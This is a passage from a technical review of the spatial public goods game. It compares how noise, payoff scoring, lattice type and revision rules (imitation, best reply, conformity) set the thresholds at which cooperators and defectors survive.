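| Corner of a large square block of cooperators | 13 | 5 | r = 3.13 |
| 2 × 2 block of defectors among cooperators | 20 | 14 | r = 4.17 |
| Cooperator one step beyond a straight border, and the defector beside it | 12 | 9 | r = 8.33 |
| Lone defector among cooperators | 23 | 20 | r = 8.33 |

A corner cooperator needs a larger r than one on a straight edge because two of its four neighbours defect. The fourth pattern arises whenever a border starts to move, since players revise one at a time. Suppose r = 3 and one defector on the border switches to cooperation. The new cooperator has defectors on three sides and earns 2.2, while the defectors to its left and right earn 5.4, so it will probably switch back if it compares itself with one of them. Defectors who break into the front row of cooperators out-earn the cooperators beside them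 by the same margin. Both strategies can therefore cross a border, and the edges of the islands become ragged.

*Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023), by Alfaro and Sanjuán, helps separate the effect of shape from that of noise. Their players used the same grid, groups and summed payoffs, but copied a neighbour only if the neighbour earned more, with ties going to cooperation. They simulated 90,000 players for 2,000 steps at each r. The share of cooperators rose in steps, with jumps at 25/7 ≈ 3.57, 25/6 ≈ 4.17 and 5.

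The steps arise because, without noise, only the sign of a payoff gap matters. Each comparison between a cooperator and a defector changes sign at 25 divided by the difference between their two counts, which is a whole number, so the dynamics stay the same between two such values. The first jump corresponds to a pattern in which the cooperator's count is 16 and the defector's is 9, so the cooperator gets ahead at 25/7. Flores and colleagues, who ran simulations with K = 0.001, also give 25/7 as the point from which cooperators at the edge of a cluster can advance.

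The shape of the clusters therefore seems to account for the gap between 2.27 and 3.57, which is most of the distance to 3.74. Noise probably explains the rest, since it makes some cooperators on the edge copy defectors who earn less.

Noise matters more at the upper threshold. Without it, a lone defector never switches below r = 25/3 (about 8.33), because it earns more than all its neighbours. Alfaro and Sanjuán therefore expected a few defectors to persist up to that point, although they left this last step out of their plot because it is barely visible. With K = 0.5, lone defectors sometimes switch by mistake. At r = 5.49, a lone defector earns 21.96 and its neighbours 20.25, so it copies a cooperator in about one comparison out of 31. A neighbour is much more likely to copy it first, but larger groups of defectors do worse. At this r, defectors in a 2 × 2 block earn 1.6 less than the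 cooperators next to them, so defectors keep shrinking back to groups of one or two. Some of these groups disappear through errors, and above r = 5.49 defectors disappear faster than they multiply.

### Payoffs from one group or from five

Szabó and Hauert scored each player only on its own group. This made the simulations faster, and they expected it to change the results only slightly. In the compulsory game, with K = 0.1 and a switching cost of 0.1, cooperators vanished at r = 4.526, with an uncertainty of about 0.001.

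The noise relative to the payoffs is the same as in the standard model, so 4.526 can be compared fairly directly with 3.74, apart from the small switching cost. Scoring players on a single group noticeably raises the value of r that cooperators need, by about 0.8.

The difference comes from how many groups count toward a player's payoff. When payoffs add up over five groups, a cooperator gets r back from its own five contributions, and each neighbour gets 2r/5 from them. The cooperator's advantage of 3r/5 grows with r and eventually covers the cost of 5. When only the player's own group counts, the cooperator and its neighbour each get r/5 from the cooperator's contribution, because each belongs to the other's group. These amounts cancel at any r, leaving the cooperator with the cost of 1.

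Under this rule, a straight border still favours cooperators from r = 5/3, and a corner from r = 2.5. Takiguchi and Nemoto derive the same 5/3 as a minimum for cooperators to survive on networks where everyone has four neighbours. But a lone defector earns exactly 1 more than its neighbours at every r, and a defector beside a cooperator who has stepped beyond a straight border earns exactly 1 more than that cooperator. Defectors can still lose once a neighbour copies the lone defector. Each of the two then has three cooperators in its group and earns 3r/5, while the cooperators next to them earn 4r/5 − 1, so the pair falls behind when r exceeds 5.

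Flores and colleagues ran the game with own-group payoffs and with payoffs summed over all five of a player's groups. At the same r, cooperation was generally higher with summed payoffs. Noise had opposite effects in the two versions. With own-group payoffs, the square grid had a mixed phase below r = 5 at K = 0.1, but at K = 0.001 the mixed phase disappeared and cooperators died out at every r below 5. With summed payoffs, cooperators did better at low noise.

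Szabó and Hauert also estimated the threshold with a pair approximation, which tracks how often each combination of strategies occurs in two neighbouring sites and estimates everything else from that. It gave 2.694 instead of 4.526. They attributed the error to correlations among more than two sites. Pair frequencies don't show whether a cooperator is on a straight edge, on a corner or one step beyond a border, and these differences largely determine whether an island grows.

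### Directed percolation

Szabó and Hauert saw isolated colonies of cooperators among the defectors when r was close to their threshold of 4.526. The colonies moved at random, merged when they met, and sometimes split in two. The share of cooperators fell towards zero in proportion to (r − 4.526)^β, with β = 0.55 ± 0.03. From both observations they concluded that the transition belongs to the directed percolation class.

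Percolation is the seeping of a liquid through a porous material. The liquid stops after a while if too few channels are open, but can reach any depth if enough are. In directed percolation, the liquid can move only one way, for example downwards.

Hinrichsen (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, describes the same process as an epidemic, with time in place of depth. Each site on a lattice is a healthy or an infected person, and infected people either recover or infect their neighbours. At a low infection rate the disease dies out and cannot return, because nobody is left to spread it. At a high rate it persists. In a very large population, a continuous transition separates these two outcomes.

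Cooperation corresponds to the infection. A defector who copies a cooperator becomes infected, and a cooperator who copies a defector recovers. Full defection is the state with no infection left, and imitators cannot leave it. The match is not exact, because a cooperator can recover only if it has a defector as a neighbour, and the chance of infection depends on payoffs several sites away.

Such differences have no effect on the exponent β. Physicists put transitions in the same universality class when they follow the same mathematical law near the threshold, whatever their microscopic rules. Hinrichsen lists models of catalytic reactions and flow through porous media in the same class as epidemics. Helbing and colleagues give β = 0.584 for directed percolation on a two-dimensional lattice, close to Szabó and Hauert's 0.55. With β = 0.584, halving the distance to the threshold reduces the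 share of cooperators by a third. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) gives β = 1 for lattices of four or more dimensions, where halving the distance would halve the share.

The same survey sets out a conjecture by Janssen and Grassberger about which models belong to the class. A model should belong if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a continuous transition into a single absorbing state.
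2. One positive quantity, such as the share of infected sites, measures how far the system is from that state.
3. Sites influence only others nearby.
4. The model has no special features, such as extra symmetries or permanent irregularities in the lattice.

Simulations strongly support the conjecture, but according to the survey it lacks a rigorous proof. The public goods game satisfies the first condition despite having two absorbing states, because only one of them is within reach near each threshold. Near the lower threshold, cooperators are the rare infection and the population can reach only full defection, while near the upper threshold defectors are the infection and it can reach only full cooperation. The fourth condition would fail in the limit of very large K, where the two strategies become interchangeable.

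In the compulsory game, Szabó and Hauert measured the exponent only at the point where cooperators vanish. The closest evidence on how defectors vanish comes from Helbing and colleagues. In one version of their model, ordinary cooperators died out, leaving only defectors and cooperators who fine them. As the fine increased, the share of defectors fell to zero with an exponent compatible with 0.584. Defectors in the standard game seem likely to vanish in the same way at r = 5.49, although the fine changes the payoffs.

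The threshold of 4.526 depends on the scoring rule, the noise and the lattice, and only the shape of the curve close to it is the same across the class. The known exponent is useful as a check, because a simulation that gives a very different β for such a transition has probably used too small a grid or an inaccurate threshold.

### Other lattices and larger groups

Flores and colleagues compared the square grid with four neighbours to four other two-dimensional lattices: the honeycomb (three neighbours), the kagome lattice of triangles that meet at their corners (four), the triangular lattice (six) and the square grid with diagonal neighbours included (eight). They also simulated lattices in three and four dimensions. Because group size varies between these lattices, they compared results at the same r/G, with K = 0.1.

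On the two-dimensional lattices, cooperation increased with the number of neighbours under both scoring rules. In the mixed phase, the grid with eight neighbours had the highest share of cooperators and the honeycomb had the lowest. The better-connected lattices still needed larger values of r itself, because each pot is split among more players. The three- and four-dimensional lattices did not fit the pattern, so cooperation does not depend on the number of neighbours alone.

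Players on the kagome lattice and the square grid have the same number of neighbours and the same group size, but two connected players share one neighbour on the kagome lattice and none on the square grid. The kagome lattice had more cooperation when players earned payoffs only from their own group, and the square grid had more when they earned payoffs from all their groups.

A shared neighbour helps clusters hold together, because cooperators inside a cluster support those on its edge. But it also means that neighbours on the kagome lattice share three pots instead of two, so a defector gains more from the cooperator next to it. With the weights of Flores and colleagues, a lone defector on the kagome lattice earns more than its neighbours until r = 12.5, compared with 8.33 on the square grid. When only a player's own group counts, a shared neighbour adds no shared pots, so only the benefit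 to clusters remains.

The low-noise runs, with K = 0.001, reveal more of the mechanism. With own-group payoffs, the share of cooperators changed at only two values of r/G, one half and 1, on every lattice where it changed at all. Above one half, clusters can grow at their corners as well as along their edges. Below 1, defectors can still break into them. What happens between the two values depends on the lattice:

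- On the triangular lattice and the grid with eight neighbours, clusters of cooperators expand while lines of defectors cut into them, and the two strategies coexist in a pattern that keeps changing. Defectors could still do this at r/G = 0.98, but not at 1.01.
- On the honeycomb, clusters can neither grow nor shrink. The only cooperators left are those in clusters that happened to form at the start.
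- On the square grid with four neighbours, defectors break in more often than clusters expand, and cooperators die out.

In a mixed phase, cooperators and defectors may keep replacing each other, or they may be frozen in a pattern left over from the initial state. The final share of cooperators does not distinguish these cases. The frozen pattern on the honeycomb lattice depends on the scoring rule. When payoffs came from all groups, the clusters could expand and cooperation in the mixed phase was high.

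Szolnoki and colleagues also compared group sizes on the square lattice, using groups of five and groups of two, in which a player plays separately with each neighbour, at the same K/G of 0.1. In groups of five, cooperators survived at a lower r/G but needed a slightly higher r/G to eliminate defectors. Larger groups therefore widened the mixed phase at both ends. They attribute the change at the lower end to players two steps apart, who affect each other's payoffs when they share a group even though they are not neighbours.

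The 2013 review by Perc and colleagues describes an extreme case with groups of 301, where clusters of cooperators are strong enough to push back defectors even when r is very small. But as defectors become rarer, each one has more contributors in its groups, and eventually defectors earn enough to invade the clusters again. Very large groups also make the details of the lattice matter less, because almost all nearby players share a pot.

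### Grid size and running time

Simulations can miss a phase or misplace a threshold, because a strategy that dies out by chance never comes back. Just above the lower threshold, cooperators survive only in a few scattered colonies, and on a small grid all of these colonies can disappear even though cooperation would survive on a larger grid. Full defection then appears to extend to a higher r than it really does. Near the upper threshold, defectors can die out in the same way, which makes full cooperation appear to begin at too low an r.

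The closer r is to a threshold, the larger the grid has to be. In directed percolation, the distance over which sites influence one another and the time the system needs to settle both grow without limit as the system approaches the threshold. The 2013 review recommends grids with sides of 200 to 1,600 players and runs of 10,000 to a million steps. Szolnoki and Perc used sides of up to 5,000 players (25 million in total) and up to 10 million steps, though they needed much of that size and time for their third strategy.

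Many papers use much smaller grids. Javarone and Battiston used 10,000 players, as did Flores and colleagues on the square grid, with runs of 100,000 steps. Grids of this size are large enough to show that a mixed phase exists and to compare lattices whose curves are clearly separated, but too small to determine a threshold to two decimal places. The values 3.74 and 5.49 come from grids of at least 160,000 players, but the papers that report them give no margin of error. Szabó and Hauert give one for 4.526, which they obtained on grids of up to 4 million players.

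The last few defectors can take an extremely long time to disappear. Alfaro and Sanjuán mention this as a reason for not plotting their final step at r = 25/3. Takiguchi and Nemoto find that on an infinite random network without noise, the share of defectors falls only as 1/t. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore still contain a few defectors and be mistaken for a mixed phase.

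The starting state can also affect whether cooperators survive. Flores and colleagues placed a small cluster of cooperators in a population of defectors at r = 4 with K = 0.001 and payoffs from all five groups, and repeated each case 1,000 times. Clusters of one cooperator and up to two cooperating neighbours always died out. Larger clusters sometimes survived, and when they did, the share of cooperators ended at about 54%, as it did from an evenly mixed random start. On the kagome lattice, the share ended at about 22%.

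So the initial cluster affected whether cooperation took hold, but not its final level. When Flores and colleagues started with 10% cooperators scattered at random, cooperation died out on the square grid but could survive on the kagome lattice, where smaller clusters are enough. The extinction on the square grid may partly reflect the grid's size. On a much larger grid, some large enough clusters would form by chance even at 10%, and one that survives can spread.

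The share of cooperators is also far more reproducible than their positions. Alfaro and Sanjuán ran pairs of simulations that differed at the start only in one player's strategy and used the same sequence of random choices. For r between 25/7 and 5, the two grids diverged until they differed at about as many sites as two unrelated grids with the same share of cooperators would, while the share stayed the same on average. Alfaro and Sanjuán call this spatial chaos, but they caution that part of the divergence may come from the randomness of the updates, since the grids also diverged, much more slowly, at r = 5, where they had not expected chaos.

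## Changing the revision rule: exact copying, near-random copying and best reply

The thresholds of 3.74 and 5.49 on the square grid hold when players copy with a little noise (K = 0.5). At K = 0 players copy only those who earn more, and at very large K they copy almost at random. Under best reply, they instead choose whichever option would earn them more. Comparing the three cases shows which features of the phases come from the payoffs and which come from copying.

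### Exact copying on a random network

Takiguchi and Nemoto studied the case K = 0 on random networks where every player has four neighbours and earns only from the group of five centred on itself. These networks have very few short loops, so a player's neighbours are almost never neighbours of each other, which makes the game much easier to analyse. They sort players into ten types by strategy and number of cooperating neighbours (0 to 4), and use one equation per type to track how its share changes as players and their neighbours switch strategy. These approximate master equations keep more detail than the pair approximation that Szabó and Hauert used.

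Suppose a cooperator with a cooperating neighbours compares itself with a defector who has b of them. The cooperator nets r(a + 1)/5 − 1 and the defector gets rb/5, so the cooperator is ahead when

a + 1 − b > 5/r.

The left side is always a whole number, so the result of a comparison can change only where 5/r passes a whole number, at r = 5, 2.5, 1.67 and so on. Without noise, a population therefore behaves exactly the same at r = 3 as at r = 4.9.

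| r | The cooperator is ahead if it has | Comparisons it wins at a random, even start |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.67 | (never ahead) | 0% |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | at least two more cooperating neighbours than the defector | 2% |
| 2.5 to 5 | at least one more | 11% |
| above 5 | at least as many | 34% |

Below r = 5/3, a cooperator never earns more than a neighbouring defector, because the cooperator has at most three cooperating neighbours and the defector has at least one. Even above r = 5, defectors earn more in two out of three comparisons at the start, so they spread first, and cooperators recover only after forming clusters.

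In simulations with 100,000 players, cooperators died out below r = 2.5. Their share jumped at r = 2.5 and again at r = 5, and did not change in between. The equations gave the same two jumps. There was no jump at r = 1.67, where cooperators start to win, but only against the most isolated defectors.

### Defectors that wander

Above r = 5 the population is almost entirely cooperative, but a few defectors remain, each repeatedly growing into a pair and shrinking back to a single defector. Either member of a pair may switch back to cooperation, so the remaining defector is sometimes one position away from where the first one stood. Takiguchi and Nemoto compare this movement to an inchworm's. When two of these small groups meet, they merge into a larger cluster that soon shrinks to one or two players, so the number of groups only falls.

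Let x be the number of wanderers in a network of N players. Each wanderer moves at a steady rate and lands next to another with a probability of roughly (x − 1)/N, so x falls at a rate proportional to x(x − 1)/N. Solving this shows that x is proportional to N/t for most of the run, so the share of defectors falls as 1/t, whatever the size of the network. Simulations with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 players followed this law until a single wanderer remained, which takes a time proportional to N.

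The last wanderer never disappears, because it has no other wanderer to merge with and never copies a poorer neighbour. A finite network without noise therefore never quite reaches full cooperation at any r above 5, though one or two defectors among 100,000 players would not be visible on most plots. On an infinite network without loops, two wanderers may never meet, so a small positive share of defectors survives. The master equations describe this infinite case, which is why they did not show the 1/t decline.

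With payoffs summed over all five of a player's groups, the jumps come at r = 25/n and the wandering occurs between r = 6.25 and r = 8.33. Takiguchi and Nemoto point out that Szolnoki and colleagues had classed this range at K = 0 as full cooperation. The disagreement concerns a tiny number of players and arises only in the exact limit K = 0, because any noise gives a lone defector some chance of switching by mistake.

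### Exact copying on the square grid

The value of 2.5 depends on the network having no short loops. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, simulated 10,000 players on a square grid who also earned only from their own group. At K = 0.01, all players defected below r = 5 and cooperated above it, just as in a large well-mixed population.

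Loops in the network probably explain the difference. Without loops, a defector outside an island of cooperators has only one neighbour in the island, so for r between 2.5 and 5 it earns less than any cooperator in the island with at least two cooperating neighbours. On the grid, a defector in a notch in the island's edge can have three cooperating neighbours. It then earns more than all three at any r below 5, and defection starts to spread into the island.

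Cooperators on the grid do better when payoffs come from five groups, surviving exact copying from r = 25/7. Alfaro and Sanjuán showed this in simulations, along with the further jumps at higher r. They also reproduced a well-known two-player game in which all players update at once, each copying the highest earner among itself and its eight neighbours. As the temptation to defect rose, the share of cooperators again changed in steps, through 14 distinct regimes. Such steps seem typical of exact copying wherever payoffs depend on counting neighbours.

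Alfaro and Sanjuán also explain why defectors persist even when r is high enough to remove the social dilemma. From r = 5 onwards, full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by switching alone. At r = 6, a lone defector on the grid earns 24 and would earn 25 by cooperating. But its neighbours earn only 22.6, so a defector that compares its earnings with theirs has no reason to switch.

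### Imitators who never settle

The wandering defector shows that a population can keep changing forever under exact copying. Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, asked whether this can happen without a network. In their model, players in a finite well-mixed population copy the highest earner, and payoffs may differ from player to player. They proved that the population always settles if everyone faces a prisoner's dilemma, which is the public goods game with G = 2. Lasting cycles require some players whose best choice is the opposite of what most others do. The ordinary public goods game has no such players, so its endless changes appear to come from the network.

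Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, prove that a population of coordinating players settles with probability 1 when players revise in random order. A player is coordinating if they become inclined towards an option only when somebody else has newly taken it up. The proof constructs a fixed sequence of revisions that brings any such population to rest from any starting state. For three players the sequence is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. If every player always has some minimum chance of being next to revise, this sequence will eventually occur.

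Players who copy their top-earning neighbour in a public goods game on a network do not meet the condition, because an additional cooperator can turn another player towards defection. In a small example, one player is inclined to cooperate because its two highest-earning neighbours cooperate. Then a player elsewhere in the network starts cooperating, which raises the income of a defector next to the first player. That defector becomes the top earner in the neighbourhood, so the first player now wants to defect. The population is therefore not guaranteed to settle.

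### How noise moves the thresholds

Szolnoki and colleagues mapped both thresholds against K on several networks, with payoffs summed over all of a player's groups. On the square grid the effect of noise depends on group size:

- In groups of two, the lower threshold reaches its minimum at an intermediate K. Towards K = 0 and towards very large K, the population switches from defection to cooperation at r = G, as under random mixing.
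- In groups of five, the lower threshold falls steadily as K approaches 0, so cooperators do best with nearly exact copying.

Szolnoki and colleagues found the same contrast on the honeycomb lattice and on random networks with four neighbours per player. On the triangular lattice, however, where neighbours also share other neighbours and so form triangles, cooperators did best near K = 0 even in groups of two. They argue that on networks without triangles, the indirect links within larger groups take the place of triangles.

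*Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* (Hauert and Szabó, 2025) measured the two-player case on the square grid much more precisely. In this version, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a benefit. Cooperators survived best at K ≈ 0.3. At K = 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted for cost-to-benefit ratios between −0.069 and 0.021. In a public goods game with G = 2, this corresponds to r between about 1.96 and 2.15, a much narrower range than the mixed phase for groups of five.

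They also measured how the two strategies disappear. The share of the vanishing strategy followed the directed percolation law, with an exponent of 0.58, at both ends of the mixed phase. This is direct evidence of how defectors vanish, but only in two-player games. The defectors' threshold was hard to find because lone defectors do so well at low noise. Just beyond the threshold, on a grid of 100 million players, fewer than one player in 100,000 was a defector, but some defectors remained after more than 10 million rounds.

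In the results of Guan and colleagues, the game with own-group payoffs on the grid behaves like the two-player game. At r = 4.8, the share of cooperators first rose and then fell as K increased. Above r = 5, it first fell and then rose when players revised one at a time. Moderate noise therefore helps the weaker strategy on both sides of r = 5. When all players revised at once, the share of cooperators above r = 5 declined steadily with K, so the outcome also depends on the order of revision.

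The lower threshold, above which cooperators survive, takes these values at the two extremes of noise:

| Setting | Nearly exact copying | Very noisy copying |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, groups of two | r = 2 | r = 2 |
| Square grid, payoff from own group of five | 5 | 5 |
| Random network, payoff from own group of five | 2.5 | 5 |
| Square grid, payoff from five groups of five | about 3.57 | 5 |

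The threshold depends strongly on the network and the scoring rule when players copy accurately, but it is always r = G when copying is very noisy.

### Near-random copying and the voter model

In the limit of very large K, players ignore payoffs and the game becomes the voter model. A cooperator is as likely to copy a neighbouring defector as the defector is to copy the cooperator. The number of cooperators therefore drifts at random, but its expected value stays constant. If everybody has the same number of neighbours, the chance that a finite population ends in full cooperation equals the starting share of cooperators. Uniform areas form, but Hauert and Szabó note that on a square grid their average size grows only with the logarithm of time.

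Takiguchi and Nemoto used the voter model to find the threshold when K is large but finite:

1. The probability of copying is then close to 1/2 − (own payoff − other's payoff)/4K.
2. The term 1/2 gives the voter model. It arranges the strategies into clusters long before payoffs have any noticeable effect.
3. The small second term then pushes the share of cooperators up or down, depending on the average payoff gap between neighbouring cooperators and defectors.
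4. In the clusters that the voter model produces, a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average. The cooperator also has itself in its group, so the average gap is r/5 − 1.

This is the same gap as in a large well-mixed population, so the mixed phase disappears and the population switches at r = 5. The fourth step also explains how the network can have no net effect. The defector already has one cooperating neighbour, the cooperator it is paired with. For the two to have equally many cooperating neighbours on average, the cooperator must have one more among its other three neighbours than the defector has among its other three. This clustering exactly offsets the defector's advantage from sharing pots with the cooperator. Takiguchi and Nemoto also obtain r = 5 when payoffs come from five groups.

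The derivation assumes an infinite network without loops. On such a network, the population reaches full cooperation whenever r is above 5, even if most players start as defectors. Takiguchi and Nemoto caution that on finite networks, and on infinite ones in one or two dimensions, the starting state can matter more than r.

Javarone and Battiston simulated the finite case on a square grid of 10,000 players, with payoffs from five groups and 100 runs per setting. As K increased, the lower and upper thresholds converged, meeting at r = 5 when K was about 10. Above that value of K, network reciprocity had no visible effect and every run ended in full cooperation or full defection. At K = 50, runs with the same r ended differently only in a narrow band around r = 5. The band widened with K, and at K = 10,000 the average share of cooperators hardly depended on r.

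They describe the intermediate range as a biased voter model, in which r > 5 favours cooperation and r < 5 favours defection, but neither outcome is guaranteed. The formula for a well-mixed population indicates roughly how strong this bias is. With a payoff gap of r − 5, an evenly split population of 10,000 ends in full cooperation with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5000(r − 5)/K)). At K = 50, this probability rises from 10% to 90% between r = 4.98 and r = 5.02. At K = 10,000, it is still only 62% at r = 6. The exponent grows with the number of players, so the range in which either state can win would be narrower on a larger grid at the same K. That range is therefore an effect of finite size, at least if the grid behaves like a well-mixed population at such high noise.

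### A few players who respond to payoffs

Javarone and Battiston also gave players different levels of noise. A fraction f copied at K = 0.5, and the rest decided whether to copy by coin flip. The mixed phase was present with f as low as about 3%, and the thresholds approached their usual values as f rose towards 1.

Surprisingly few payoff-sensitive players are enough to sustain the mixed phase. If everybody has K = 10, the mixed phase has just vanished, although a player facing a payoff gap of 2 is 10 percentage points more likely to copy a better-paid neighbour than a worse-paid one. If 3% of players have K = 0.5 and the others flip coins, the average difference for the same gap is only 3 points, yet the mixed phase exists. The average response therefore cannot explain why the mixed phase survives.

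The outcome probably depends on the shape of the response to payoff gaps. At K = 10 the response is nearly proportional to the gap, so the population follows the average gap, which changes sign at r = 5. At K = 0.5 a player responds almost as strongly to a gap of 2 as to a gap of 10, so the outcome depends on how often cooperators earn more than defectors at the borders of their clusters. Players who decide by coin flip weaken the effect of these comparisons without changing which strategy they favour.

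Javarone and Battiston call players with K = 0.5 rational. These players are rational only in the sense that they copy successful players, and they never check whether the copied strategy would earn a good payoff in their own position.

Differences in players' influence can also affect cooperation. Guan and colleagues divided players into two types and made everybody less likely to copy players of the second type. At r = 4.8 and K = 0.1, cooperation was highest when roughly a third of the players had full influence and the others had very little. Cooperation increased as the second type's influence decreased.

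### Best reply

On the square grid with payoffs from five groups, a cooperator pays 1 into each of five pots and gets back r/5 of that contribution from each. Cooperating therefore changes the player's payoff by r − 5, whatever the neighbours do. A best replier considers only this difference.

Under best reply, every player defects at its first revision if r < 5 and cooperates if r > 5. Each player switches at most once, and the population is uniform once everyone has revised. The starting mix, the shape of the clusters and the grid do not affect the outcome. Above r = 5 the population can leave full defection, because the first player to revise starts contributing.

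Sakhaei and colleagues show that best repliers in a public goods game satisfy their convergence condition on any network, so the population always settles. They also state that players cooperate only if r is at least the square of the group size, or 25 on the grid. This threshold counts only the return from the player's own pot. Including the returns from all five pots lowers it to r ≥ 5. The convergence result still holds, because it requires only that a player's preference does not depend on what others do.

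### Best reply with noise

*Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) notes that the logit rule, the noisy form of best reply, leads to very different results from imitation. On the grid, a player revising by this rule cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^((5 − r)/K)).

This probability is the same for all players at all times, so it is also the long-run share of cooperators. The population gets close to it after a few revisions per player, from any starting state. At K = 0.5 the result differs from imitation at almost every r:

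| r | Copying, K = 0.5 | Best reply without noise | Best reply, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | full defection | full defection | 2% cooperate |
| 4 | mixed | full defection | 12% |
| 4.5 | mixed | full defection | 27% |
| 5 | mixed | both options pay the same | 50% |
| 5.25 | mixed | full cooperation | 62% |
| 6 | full cooperation | full cooperation | 88% |
| 7 | full cooperation | full cooperation | 98% |

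The values in the last column follow a smooth curve, with no threshold at which a strategy appears or dies out, and hence no phase transition. On a grid of 10,000 players at r = 6, about 1,200 would be defecting at any moment, scattered at random because each player chooses independently of the others.

Here the comparison with magnets is exact. The magnetization, M = tanh((r − 5)/2K), follows the formula for spins that do not influence each other, in an external field r − 5 at temperature K. Szabó and Hauert had suggested these roles for r and K. In a real magnet, the sudden ordering below a critical temperature comes from forces between spins. The linear game has no equivalent of these forces, because one player's contribution doesn't change what another gains by contributing.

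*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) cites a more general result for potential games, in which the change in a single function equals a player's gain from switching. When players revise one at a time by the logit rule, the long-run probability of each arrangement follows the formula that physicists use for a system at a fixed temperature. On the grid, that function is (r − 5) times the number of cooperators, so it doesn't depend on who is next to whom.

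Nakamura, Contesini and Martinez (2018), in *Cooperation risk and Nash equilibrium*, also find no correlation between players' strategies in a single group. Their formula for the share of cooperators is different, though: they start from the earnings of the whole group and subtract a term for the risk of cooperating. In a large group, half of the players then cooperate at r ≈ 2, rather than at r = G as under noisy best reply.

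The absence of a phase transition depends on the pot growing in proportion to contributions. If a pot pays out only when everybody contributes, a player's gain from contributing depends on what its neighbours do, and players who choose their best reply can remain in either full defection or full cooperation. This coupling between choices, like that between spins in a magnet, makes ordered phases possible without any copying.

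### Copying only when it pays

Govaert, Ramazi and Cao (2021), in *Rationality, Imitation and Rational Imitation in Spatial Public Goods Games*, combine imitation with best reply. They argue that best reply usually leads to payoffs far below what the group could achieve, while imitation allows more cooperation but can prevent the population from settling. Their "rational imitators" copy a successful neighbour only if the change would raise their own payoff. They prove that such a population stops changing after a finite time on any network, and report that it can sustain high levels of cooperation at small r.

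In the linear game, the changes must stop because each player has one option that gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, and a rational imitator switches only to that option. Each player therefore switches at most once, so the number of changes cannot exceed the number of players.

Under rational imitation on the grid with r below 5, no defector ever becomes a cooperator, so any cooperators that remain were there from the start. Their share can only fall, but it may stop falling early. On a straight border between the two strategies at r = 4, a cooperator earns 9.4 and the defector opposite earns 5.6. The cooperator would gain 1 by defecting but has no better-paid defector to copy. The defector has a better-paid cooperator to copy but would lose 1 by cooperating. Neither switches, so the border stays where it is.

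### Which features come from copying

The value r = G comes from the payoffs, since it marks the switch from defection to cooperation under random mixing, near-random copying and exact best reply. On a network, copying adds a mixed phase around this value because players compare themselves with others whose surroundings differ from their own. A cooperator inside a cluster can therefore look successful at an r where cooperating lowers its own payoff. Best repliers don't compare themselves with others, so clusters don't sustain cooperation among them.

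Copying also allows the whole population to settle on one strategy. Imitators cannot bring back a strategy that has disappeared, even when their copying is noisy, so full cooperation is possible at K = 0.5. Noisy best repliers keep trying both strategies, so at any time a few choose the worse one. At r = 6, the payoffs alone explain why most best repliers cooperate, but full cooperation among imitators also depends on the copying rule.

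Noise can therefore have opposite effects under the two rules. On the grid at r = 6, exact imitation leaves a few defectors, and raising K to 0.5 removes them. Exact best reply at the same r produces full cooperation, but raising K to 0.5 turns 12% of the players into defectors.

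## Populations that include conformists

Players who copy others and players who choose a best reply both respond to payoffs. A conformist instead adopts the strategy that most of its neighbours use, whatever that strategy earns. On the square grid, enough conformists remove the mixed phase, in which cooperators and defectors coexist. Following the majority favours neither strategy, so conformists can speed up the move to full defection as well as to full cooperation.

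### Copying the majority

On the square grid, a conformist revising its strategy adopts the one that most of its four neighbours use. If they are split two and two, it picks either strategy with equal probability. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, allow for rare mistakes by replacing the payoffs in the Fermi formula with counts of neighbours using each strategy. At their noise level, a conformist who agrees with three of its four neighbours abandons its strategy about once in 22,000 revisions.

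Suppose that everybody in a large well-mixed population is a conformist who looks at four random players. If a share x of the population cooperates, a revising player ends up cooperating with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

When a fraction x = 0.6 of the population cooperates, a revising player cooperates with probability 0.65, compared with 0.6 in the voter model, so the majority grows. Full cooperation and full defection are both stable, and x = 0.5 separates the starting points that lead to each. The dynamics do not depend on the multiplication factor r.

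Krapivsky and Redner, in *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, analyse a similar process in which three random players at a time adopt the majority view among them. The time until everyone agrees grows only with the logarithm of the population size, and the initial minority rarely wins. By their formula, a population that starts with 45% cooperators has about a 16% chance of reaching full cooperation if it has 100 members and about a 0.08% chance if it has 1,000. In the voter model, the chance is 45% for both sizes.

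Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, combine conformity and payoffs in one equation for two-player games. A player revises as a conformist with probability a and compares payoffs otherwise. For the public goods game under the Fermi rule, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − a) tanh(Δ/2K) + a(2x − 1)],

with Δ = r/G − 1 as before. For r = 4, G = 5 and K = 0.5, full cooperation becomes stable once a exceeds about 0.165. At a = 0.5, a population needs to start with more than 60% cooperators to get there. From an even split the conformist term is zero, so payoffs decide the direction and the switch stays at r = G. In a well-mixed population, conformity therefore makes the starting mix matter, but it cannot rescue cooperators who start with half the population or less when r is below G.

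### Smooth borders and frozen stripes

A conformist on a straight border between cooperators and defectors has three neighbours with its own strategy and one with the other, so it does not change. A conformist one step beyond the border has three neighbours with the other strategy and switches back. At the corner of an island, a conformist has two neighbours with each strategy and may switch. Borders therefore straighten, and small islands lose their corners and shrink. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to surface tension, which pulls a drop of water into a compact shape. The voter model lacks this effect, and its borders stay ragged.

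Majority copying also removes isolated players, including the lone defectors that payoff-based imitation preserves on the grid. A conformist whose four neighbours all play the opposite strategy switches at its next revision, whether it is a cooperator or a defector.

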